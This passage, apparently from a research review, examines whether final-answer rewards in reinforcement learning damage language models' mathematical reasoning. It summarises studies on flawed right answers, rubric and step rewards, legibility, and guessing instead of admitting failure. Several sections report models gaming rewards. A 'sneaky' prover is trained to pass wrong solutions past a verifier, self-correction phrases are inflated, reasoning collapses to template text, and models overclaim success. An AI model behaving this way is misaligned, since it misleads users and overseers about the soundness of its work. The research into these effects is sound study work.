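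Mang and colleagues call the sudden jumps "miracle steps" and suspect that the model sometimes recalls an answer from pretraining. To test this, they had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They argue that a final-answer reward reinforces this recall because a recalled answer gets the same reward as a derived one.

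The probe is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because a model can have the right answer among 64 candidates without knowing which one is right. On one problem where the answer was 809, the list also included 1012, 675 and 1350. Still, reinforcement learning samples many responses to each problem, so a model that only occasionally produces the right number will sometimes be rewarded for it. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is a correlation. They also counted the flaws only after training, so their counts cannot show whether the reward made any of them more common.

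### Why valid reasoning should gain on average

The best argument against the strong claim is a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. According to the theorem, a final-answer reward favours valid reasoning even though nobody checks it.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses to a problem whose reasoning is valid, meaning both accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a response with valid reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a response with flawed reasoning does. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, that the group is large enough for its averages to be stable, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. The mean reward is then

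$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

The average reward is $\alpha$ for valid reasoning and $\beta$ for flawed reasoning, so if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are

$$\text{valid: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, valid reasoning has a positive expected advantage and flawed reasoning has a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO then makes valid reasoning steadily more common.

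In the group of eight, all right answers got the same reward, but valid arguments still scored higher on average. Both valid arguments got +1. Of the six flawed arguments, two got +1 and four got −1, for an average of −0.33. Training reinforces the two flawed arguments that reached right answers, but it discourages flawed reasoning overall because most flawed reasoning leads to wrong answers.

The main assumption is reasonable for most problems, because a flawed argument needs some luck to reach the right answer, and a valid one misses it only through a slip such as a copying error. By the same logic, a final-answer reward should strengthen other habits that help a model get answers right, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports an example. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" in R1-Zero's responses and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Taken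 at face value, this means that a reward for answers alone taught the model to check its work more often. But the responses also got longer, which would raise the count by itself, and a model can write "wait" without finding an error.

This suggests a more precise version of the weak claim. A final-answer reward can teach a model to justify steps when doing so helps it find the right answer, but not when the justification serves only to convince a reader, such as a proof that an already correct list of solutions is complete.

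### Does the share of sound arguments rise in training?

Wen and colleagues tested their theory on DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by applying the DAPO recipe directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The surveys of proofs lack this kind of before-and-after comparison, although the test used problems with final answers rather than proofs.

They compared the models on two measures. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K is the chance that at least one has both the right answer and a valid chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Researchers had taken such results as a sign that reinforcement learning only helps a model find answers it could already reach.

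On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model clearly outperformed the base model at every value of K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with integer answers. The gap was largest on the 2025 edition, which came out after the base model's training data ended. Many of the base model's correct answers relied on flawed reasoning. Training made less difference on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could already solve most of the problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and allows less restricted answer formats.

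These results depend on the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a newer version of R1. Wen and colleagues had it check each response several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts, and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes but do not remove a consistent bias. When Ding and colleagues tested models as judges of reasoning, many were too critical, flagging minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. If this judge has a similar fault, it might mark down a base model for untidy writing, and some of the gap would reflect style. Style seems unlikely to account for all of it, given the flaws in the base model's work that Wen and colleagues found when they reviewed it by hand.

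Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see how the reasoning changed. They used 17,000 problems, which they called easy if the base model got at least one right answer in 64 tries and hard if it got none. Among right answers, the share with valid reasoning rose from the start of training on both easy and hard problems, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model was getting nearly every answer right on many of the easy problems, while a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so problems with nearly all right answers provide the least training signal.

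Ding and colleagues found no such rise in a smaller model. They first used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the reasoning of three models, and found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of right answers. They then trained one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a final-answer reward. Its accuracy improved steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to know why only one found a slow improvement in reasoning.

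As a model's accuracy rises, it can produce more right answers with flawed reasoning even if their share of all right answers stays constant. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of right answers still have flawed reasoning. In every 100 responses, right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6 to 18, so a user who checks only the answers will accept more bad arguments. Sound responses also rise, from 14 to 42, so unsound responses of all kinds fall from 86 to 58.

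Neither study found that flawed reasoning became more common among right answers, although a simple version of the strong claim predicts that it would. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the reward slowly improves reasoning on problems with a final answer. Particular bad habits could still become more common while reasoning improves overall.

### A shortcut can gain while flawed reasoning loses

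The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one category, but training acts on individual responses. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 20% of responses have valid reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right final answer, compared with 30% of flawed responses. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The expected advantage is then about +0.97 for valid reasoning and −0.24 for flawed reasoning, as the theorem predicts.

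Now suppose that half of the flawed responses use a shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the other half never give the right answer. Flawed responses overall still give the right answer 30% of the time, so the averages do not change.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Chance of a right answer | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
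| Shortcut | 40% | 60% | +0.36 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 40% | 0% | −0.85 |
| All flawed reasoning | 80% | 30% | −0.24 |

The shortcut gets a positive advantage because its success rate of 60% is above the group's mean of 42%. Training makes the shortcut more common, at least at first, even though every assumption of the theorem holds. Wen and colleagues accept that the reward can reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's biases happen to lead to right answers, but they attribute this to cases where $\alpha$ is not greater than $\beta$, whereas in this example $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$.

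The example also casts doubt on their expectation that $\beta$ will fall during training. As the flawed responses that never succeed die out, the shortcut makes up more of the remaining flawed reasoning, so the success rate of flawed reasoning rises from 30% towards 60% and the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ narrows.

The shortcut's gains would not last on this problem. If the responses that are never right disappeared, leaving one valid response for every two shortcuts, the mean reward would be 0.7. The shortcut would then have a below-average reward and an expected advantage of about −0.22, so training would begin to suppress it. This is similar to Ding and colleagues' description of right answers with flawed reasoning, which help a model improve early in training but hold it back later.

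But training suppresses a shortcut only if valid reasoning gets the right answer more often. When a guess from small cases is right as often as a full derivation, as on the question about 50 odd numbers, a final-answer reward favours neither. Shortcuts also last longer on problems that the model can rarely solve properly. If only 1% of responses in the example had valid reasoning, and the rest were split evenly as before, flawed reasoning would have an average advantage of about −0.01 and the shortcut about +0.64. Training would barely push the model towards valid reasoning, because there would be so few valid responses to reinforce.

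Grading each step would not necessarily solve this. Singh and colleagues tested a step reward that has the model continue a partial solution several times and measures how often it reaches the right answer. A step earns credit if it raises that success rate. A correct guess based on four cases could therefore earn a lot of credit, because the right answer follows from it nearly every time. To discourage unjustified claims, a step reward has to depend on whether the step is valid, not only on whether it helps reach the right answer.

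This kind of step reward also takes a lot of computation, because the extra continuations made up 91% of all the tokens the models generated in training. On one small Qwen model, the step reward ended 14.3 percentage points behind the ordinary final-answer reward when both used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. Singh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results do not show whether the reasoning improved. The results help explain why developers still give every token the same credit.

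### From answer problems to proof problems

Everything so far concerns answer problems. No one appears to have published a direct test of whether the habits carry over to proofs. In such a test, experts would grade a model's proofs before and after training on answer problems alone.

Accuracy gains sometimes carry over to questions unlike those used in training. *DeepSeekMath* reports that its model did better on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones, after reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions from two English datasets. But those benchmarks also scored final answers. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study did not improve on Minerva, where the subject and the form of the answers differed from its training. A proof differs even more from an integer answer, so we cannot assume that better reasoning on contest questions leads to better proofs.

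Bad habits might carry over from final-answer training to proofs more easily than skills do, because boxing an answer or extending a pattern takes no mathematical ability. But the words "prove that" might lead a model to draw on the proofs it saw in pretraining and set aside its answer-finding habits. Boxes in models' answers to USAMO problems suggest that some of these habits persist, at least in formatting.

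The training of NVIDIA's model for the 2026 IMO provides indirect evidence for the weak claim. Moshkov and colleagues took a general model that NVIDIA had finished training and applied reinforcement learning with a proof reward. They used 9,597 problems that the model could prove in one to three of four attempts. Its scores on 133 separate proof problems, graded by GPT-5.5, rose rapidly, so the earlier training had evidently not fully developed its ability to write proofs. But the new training used proof problems, so it does not show whether rewarding careful reasoning on final-answer problems would have had the same effect.

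## What happens to the reasoning when only the reward is changed?

Models usually reason better when researchers reward the reasoning as well as the answer, rather than the answer alone, which supports the weak claim. The strong claim has less support. In one study, training models only for correct answers made their solutions harder for people to check. In another, it made the written reasoning worse on many puzzles but better on hard mathematics problems. All of these experiments used problems with final answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about proofs.

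### Grade-school word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early and unusually broad comparison at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and reasoning error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. People read 200 right-answer solutions from each trained model to estimate reasoning error.

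One copy of the model learned by imitating the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, so it had a human example for every step. Another copy saw only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and then learned from its own attempts. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on every one with the right final answer, and repeated the process. This is a simple form of final-answer reward, because only the final answer, not the argument, determines which solutions the model trains on.

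In the test, each copy again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the system submitted one. It chose either by majority vote on the final answer or by using a learned grader, a second model that scores solutions.

| Training | Choice of solution | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
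| Imitation of human solutions | Learned grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final-answer reward | Learned grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Grader's score as reward | Learned grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then grader's score as reward | Learned grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step reward | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The final-answer reward produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, but more of its right answers had wrong steps in their reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

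Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in more than the reward, since imitation also supplies thousands of human solutions. Two copies of the model allow a closer comparison, because both started from five examples and both used a learned grader in the test. Reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the researchers replaced the final-answer reward with the grader's score. This supports the weak claim, because the same model could learn to make fewer wrong steps on the same problems. However, the two copies also differed in their training data. The copy with the grader's score trained on only the best of its 96 solutions to each problem, while the other trained on every solution with a right answer.

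Uesato and colleagues trained the grader only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and never showed it labels for individual steps. Surprisingly, its judgments of individual steps matched human labels 85% of the time and final-answer labels only 77%. They suspect that a grader can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. Final answers therefore contain some information about which steps are sound, but a direct final-answer reward makes poor use of it. They caution that this may not hold in other domains, because on problems like these a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. It may also fail on olympiad problems, where a guess from small cases often gives the right answer.

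The paper's main result is a fall in reasoning error from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward because the models and training also differed. The 14.0% came from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that learned the task only from examples in its prompt. The 3.4% came from a model that had imitated human solutions and then trained on the scores of the learned grader. The 3.4% also isn't clearly better than the 3.8% for the step reward, because the raters often disagreed. It would be 0% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 6.8% if one rater were enough.

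The raters marked a step as a major mistake only if it was incorrect or if the solution could not succeed without undoing it. They would accept a true statement that lacked justification, so these figures don't directly measure how often a model skips its justification.

### Rubrics for competition problems

Mang and colleagues came closer to changing only the reward, and they did count missing justification as a flaw. They trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-4B on the same roughly 9,000 problems, with the same algorithm and settings. One copy received a final-answer reward, while the other received a grade from 0 to 10 for its whole solution, which worked like a proof reward applied to problems with final answers.

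To produce these grades, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric, or marking scheme, for each problem. The rubrics targeted flaws the researchers had found in earlier solutions. For example, a rubric might give points for checking that a divisor is not zero, or for proving a pattern in general instead of testing a few cases. The researchers then trained a small model to grade solutions against the rubrics.

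The main test used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The final-answer copy produced at least one right answer with valid reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric copy on 62.6%. Gemini judged whether the reasoning was valid. Human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts and found that it had accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the final-answer copy and 1 of 153 from the rubric copy. It rejected about a sixth of the sound solutions from each. Its mistakes therefore don't explain the rubric copy's lead.

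The rubric copy produced more valid solutions partly because it solved more problems. When the reasoning did not have to be valid, the final-answer copy's score rose by 31.2 points to about 58%, and the rubric copy's rose by 21.3 points to about 84%. Better justification also contributed to the lead, since about three quarters of the rubric copy's solved problems had valid reasoning, compared with just under half of the final-answer copy's.

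The annotators' labels suggest a smaller effect on ordinary attempts. They judged 152 of 403 right answers from the final-answer copy to be flawed (38%), compared with 153 of 457 from the rubric copy (33%). A difference that small could be due to chance. The rubric copy produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 from the final-answer copy, mostly because it got more answers right.

The rubric reward had a clearer effect on the kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues report these counts for four of the six kinds that they had identified in right answers:

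| Flaw | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping to a correct result with no derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Assuming something unproved that happens to be true | 213 | 167 |
| Making an error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Unexplained jumps fell by 71%, more than any other flaw in the table. This fits the idea that the model may recall some of these answers from pretraining, since a rubric that requires each step to follow from the last gives little reward for a recalled answer. Harmless errors became more common, probably because the copy trained with the rubric wrote longer solutions and so had more chances to make them.

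The 71% figure probably overstates the improvement. The researchers wanted to study flaws that a rubric could catch, so they excluded solutions that received a perfect score against the rubric. The table therefore omits any unexplained jump that the rubric did not catch. Such cases were not rare, since 17.6% of the solutions that the small grading model gave full marks were still flawed.

These results support the weak claim, since a final-answer reward left in place many unexplained jumps that a different reward removed. They don't test the strong claim, because the researchers don't report the base model's flaw rate before training.

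The main confound is that a rubric contains information about how to solve the problem. Gemini is far stronger than the model in training, and its rubrics list the facts a solution must establish. A partly correct solution with a wrong answer can earn some of the points, so the copy trained with rubrics could learn from problems on which the copy trained on final answers earned nothing. The rubric-trained copy may therefore have learned more mathematics as well as better habits. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the ability of the model that wrote them. Having Gemini grade solutions without rubrics would have helped, but they estimate that this control would need about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one.

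Four leading models from 2025 also attempted 32 questions that the copy trained on final-answer rewards had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Each model tried each question once, and people checked the reasoning.

| Model | Right answers | With flawed reasoning | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
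| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

One question asked for the last digit of the sum of row 2,023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude calculated the early rows, saw that a quantity had the same value at row 21 as at row 1, and claimed without proof that it would repeat forever. These much stronger models made the same mistake of guessing from small cases. The rates don't describe ordinary performance, because the researchers chose questions on which flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. o4-mini's rate may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether the reasoning was sound.

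### Rewarding each step

A rubric that gives one grade to a whole solution still reinforces its good and bad steps equally. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge to check the steps of 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions (194 of 388) had at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right.

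They then trained copies of the model with different rewards. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 67.3% with the DAPO recipe's final-answer reward, 69.0% with one rubric grade per solution, and 72.5% with rubric grades for individual steps added to the final-answer reward. So grading the reasoning can help a model find more right answers than rewarding the final answer alone. As in the Qwen3-4B experiment, a stronger model wrote the rubrics, in this case GPT-5.

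Xie and colleagues provide little evidence about the reasoning itself. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the copy trained with step grades got 14 right answers, and the judge found every step correct in all 14 solutions. The copy trained with one grade per solution got 12 right answers, and the judge found every step correct in 10 of those solutions. These numbers are too small to show whether the two rewards affect reasoning differently, and the comparison leaves out the copy trained with a final-answer reward.

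They also found that a rubric can reward the appearance of care. When each solution received a single grade, the average number of self-correction phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4. Many responses went round in circles, and these were right only 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the rest. Harder problems may have caused some of the circling, but the result is another reason not to read too much into the rise in such phrases during R1-Zero's training.

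### Are solutions worse than before training?

Uesato and colleagues compared the model that had imitated human solutions before and after further training with a final-answer reward, a comparison that can test the strong claim. The model's answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its reasoning error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. They note that the rise is not statistically significant.

Whether reasoning error rose or fell depends on how one counts errors. It fell slightly, from 4.8% to 4.6%, counting only errors that both raters marked, but rose from 18.0% to 19.6% counting errors that either rater marked. When the learned grader chose which solution to submit, reasoning error fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. The weak claim predicts this pattern of more right answers with little change in the reasoning behind them. The copy that started from five examples had a much higher reasoning error of 19.8%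 after final-answer training, but nobody measured its reasoning before that training, so we can't conclude that the reward made it worse.

The best evidence that training for right answers can make solutions worse comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured legibility by how accurately people with limited time could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical writing, including human proofs, and trained it on grade-school problems, rewarding only the right final answer.

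The model became much more accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's solutions being very different from those that people write.

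This supports the clarity part of the strong claim, because it compares the same model before and after the reward. It is weaker evidence about unjustified steps, because a valid solution can also be hard to follow if it uses an unfamiliar layout or leaves the reader to do too much arithmetic. A more accurate model's remaining mistakes may also be subtler, which would make its wrong solutions harder to spot even if its style had not changed. But a proof has to convince a reader, so a loss of clarity would matter even if every step were valid.

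Kirchner and colleagues then changed the reward so that it also depended on whether a weaker model could check the solution. Their method pits a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, which had used only about a thousandth as much computing power in pretraining. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether the prover's solutions have the right answer.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. As a helpful prover, it earns a high reward for a right solution that the verifier finds convincing. As a sneaky prover, it earns a high reward for a wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing.
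3. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People could still judge the helpful prover's solutions accurately. Over the rounds, they became better at judging helpful solutions and worse at judging sneaky ones. Rewarding a model for convincing a checker can therefore improve its explanations or its deceptions, depending on whether the reward also requires a correct answer.

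As in the DeepMind experiment, the only labels were whether final answers were right, and the verifier learned from these. A developer with no graded solutions can therefore still build a reward that responds to the reasoning. In both experiments, the difference came from having a second model read the solution before the score was set.

The follow-up paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes splitting the work between two models. One trains only to get right answers, and a "translator" then learns to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. This suits a model that has found a full argument but explained it badly, and is less promising when the model guessed, because there is no argument to translate.

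### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

A model may also write out reasoning that did not influence its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether final-answer rewards encourage this.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every $k$ up to the full length $T$ and compare each probability with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning:

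$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and a Bernoulli distribution describes an event that either happens or doesn't (here, giving the original answer). If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it writes anything and the probability stays there, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few tokens and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

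Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without. A response scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A model might rely on its four sums to answer the question about the first 50 odd numbers, which would give its reasoning a high CIR. The reasoning would also have a high SR, because a reader who saw only "the pattern continues, so the sum is 50²" could recover 2,500. A model can therefore score high on both measures with a guess, although low scores are a sign of poor written reasoning.

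The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but had not been through RLVR. Yu and colleagues trained it separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems that includes algebra, ciphers, word sorting and logic puzzles. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks.

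This is probably because the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. The researchers trained more copies to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote reasoning were about 18 points more accurate.

A final-answer reward does nothing to preserve reasoning that doesn't help the model reach the answer. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. By the end of training, its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its instructions.

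These results support the strong claim on the tasks where the scores fell, since they compare the same model before and after training with a final-answer reward. But the training algorithm may have caused part of the fall. Short reasoning tended to score low on both measures, and the original form of GRPO favours short responses among those with correct answers. If the researchers used that form, a different version might have preserved more of the reasoning under the same reward.

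The result for hard mathematics was the opposite. Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11% | 56% |
| CIR | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| SR | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Both measures rose under a final-answer reward alone, which counts against the strong claim for this kind of problem. The result also agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that valid reasoning slowly became more common during such training. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point threshold on the puzzles isn't a general rule. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model needs its reasoning to find the answer, and on hard competition problems it usually does.

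If this pattern carries over to proofs, a final-answer reward would improve the steps that help a model find a result and could weaken those that only help convince a reader. No experiment has yet separated these two kinds of steps within a proof.

### Repairing the reasoning

The collapse in reasoning on the puzzles was avoidable. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples, and the model was trained on their reasoning without the final answers.

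With no examples, SR dropped from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during the later reinforcement learning. With 64 examples it ended at about 0.65, and with 512 at about 0.75. CIR ended at about 0.05 with no examples and at about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy improved too, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The same reward degraded the reasoning of a model that started with poor examples of its own and improved the reasoning of one that had seen good examples. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the strong claim in which the reward always damages reasoning. It could also help explain the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on proofs, if the two models had learned different habits before reinforcement learning.

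CIR and SR also generally rose when Yu and colleagues added either one to the final-answer reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after deleting any paraphrase of the question. Much of the improvement remained.

The version that rewards CIR avoids the main confound in the rubric experiments. It calculates the extra reward from the model's own probabilities, so a stronger model can't have supplied any knowledge of the solution. At least for small models and puzzles, this is good evidence for the weak claim that the model could already write more useful reasoning, and that a final-answer reward alone had not taught it to.

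## Does the same reward teach models to claim success they have not reached?

A final-answer reward gives a model a reason to guess instead of admitting failure. In one study, models declined unanswerable problems less often after training with such a reward than before. There is less evidence that the reward teaches models to sound sure of their guesses, because they were already very overconfident before training.

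### Unproved steps and false claims are separate faults

Suppose a solver adds up the first few odd numbers and writes, "The pattern holds in four cases, but I have not proved it." The solution lacks a justification but makes no false claim. Another solver might justify every line of an argument about even values of n, overlook the odd ones, and wrongly write, "This completes the proof." Real models can also have more of one fault, missing justification or false claims of completion, than the other, as o3 did in Dekoninck and colleagues' survey.

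A model may falsely claim that its proof is complete because it fails to detect a gap, or because it detects the gap and does not report it. A final-answer reward could affect how well the model detects gaps or whether it reports them.

### Why guessing beats admitting failure

Under a final-answer reward, a guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, while "I could not solve this" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above zero.

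If only one of the eight responses in a GRPO group is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each, whether they are wrong guesses or honest admissions of failure. Suppose the group contains two admissions and six guesses, one of which is right by luck. The guesses then average about +0.13, compared with −0.38 for the admissions, so training on this group makes the model guess more and admit failure less.

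If all eight responses fail, the reward gives no signal. The pressure against admitting failure therefore comes from problems that the model sometimes solves. An admission would be most useful on problems that the model never solves, but the pressure affects those only if the habit of not admitting failure carries over to them.

This calculation explains why a model might stop declining to answer, but not why it would overstate its success. A model that writes "My best guess is 2,500, though I have not proved it" earns the same final-answer reward as one that writes "This proves that the sum is 2,500," so admitting that it has no proof does not reduce its reward.

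Training could still discourage warnings indirectly if they appear more often in wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when models hedged without being asked to, their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. If the same holds among responses to a single problem, hedged responses would tend to get below-average advantages, and hedging would become rarer. But these figures combine answers to different questions, so models may hedge more on harder questions.

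### Tests create the same incentive

Developers also compare models with tests that reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way, including the mathematics sets MATH and Omni-MATH. Developers who use such scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models may favour models that guess, even if the training rewards don't encourage guessing.

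Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining alone produces false statements, even from text without errors. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, they show that a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This bound doesn't apply to proofs, where the errors are of a different kind, but the result shows that a model can make plausible false statements before any reinforcement learning.

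A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing pays only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%.

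In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 factual questions along with scoring rules like this one. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but still answered too often. Under the rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

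### Unanswerable problems before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared models before and after training, as is needed to test the incentive argument. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems with a final-answer reward. The prompts instructed the models to box "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. They then tested the models on problems with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information.

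One of these problems, about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, lacked a key piece of information. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, which the problem did not state, and boxed the answer 37. This resembles an unjustified step in a proof, because the whole solution depends on an assumption the model gave no reason for.

All four models refused less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems before training and 8% after. This supports the strong claim about admissions of failure and fits the calculation about guessing. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0.

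The models rarely refused even before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and about 20%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the unanswerable word problems before training, and training with the final-answer reward raised that to 92%. Song and colleagues counted only a boxed "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words was counted as not refusing.

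They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table gives refusal rates on the same word problems.

| Model | Final-answer reward on answerable problems | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

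The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%, before it refused often. The other three needed only a modest change in training, which supports the weak claim that they could learn to refuse but a final-answer reward had not taught them to. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but fell by as much as 10 on one small test.

This repair would not necessarily teach a model to admit that a proof has failed. The revised reward teaches the model to recognise faulty questions, but it still gives 0 for "I don't know" on every problem that has an answer, however hard. To admit that it can't prove a true theorem, a model has to recognise that its own attempt is faulty.

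### Rewarding honest confidence

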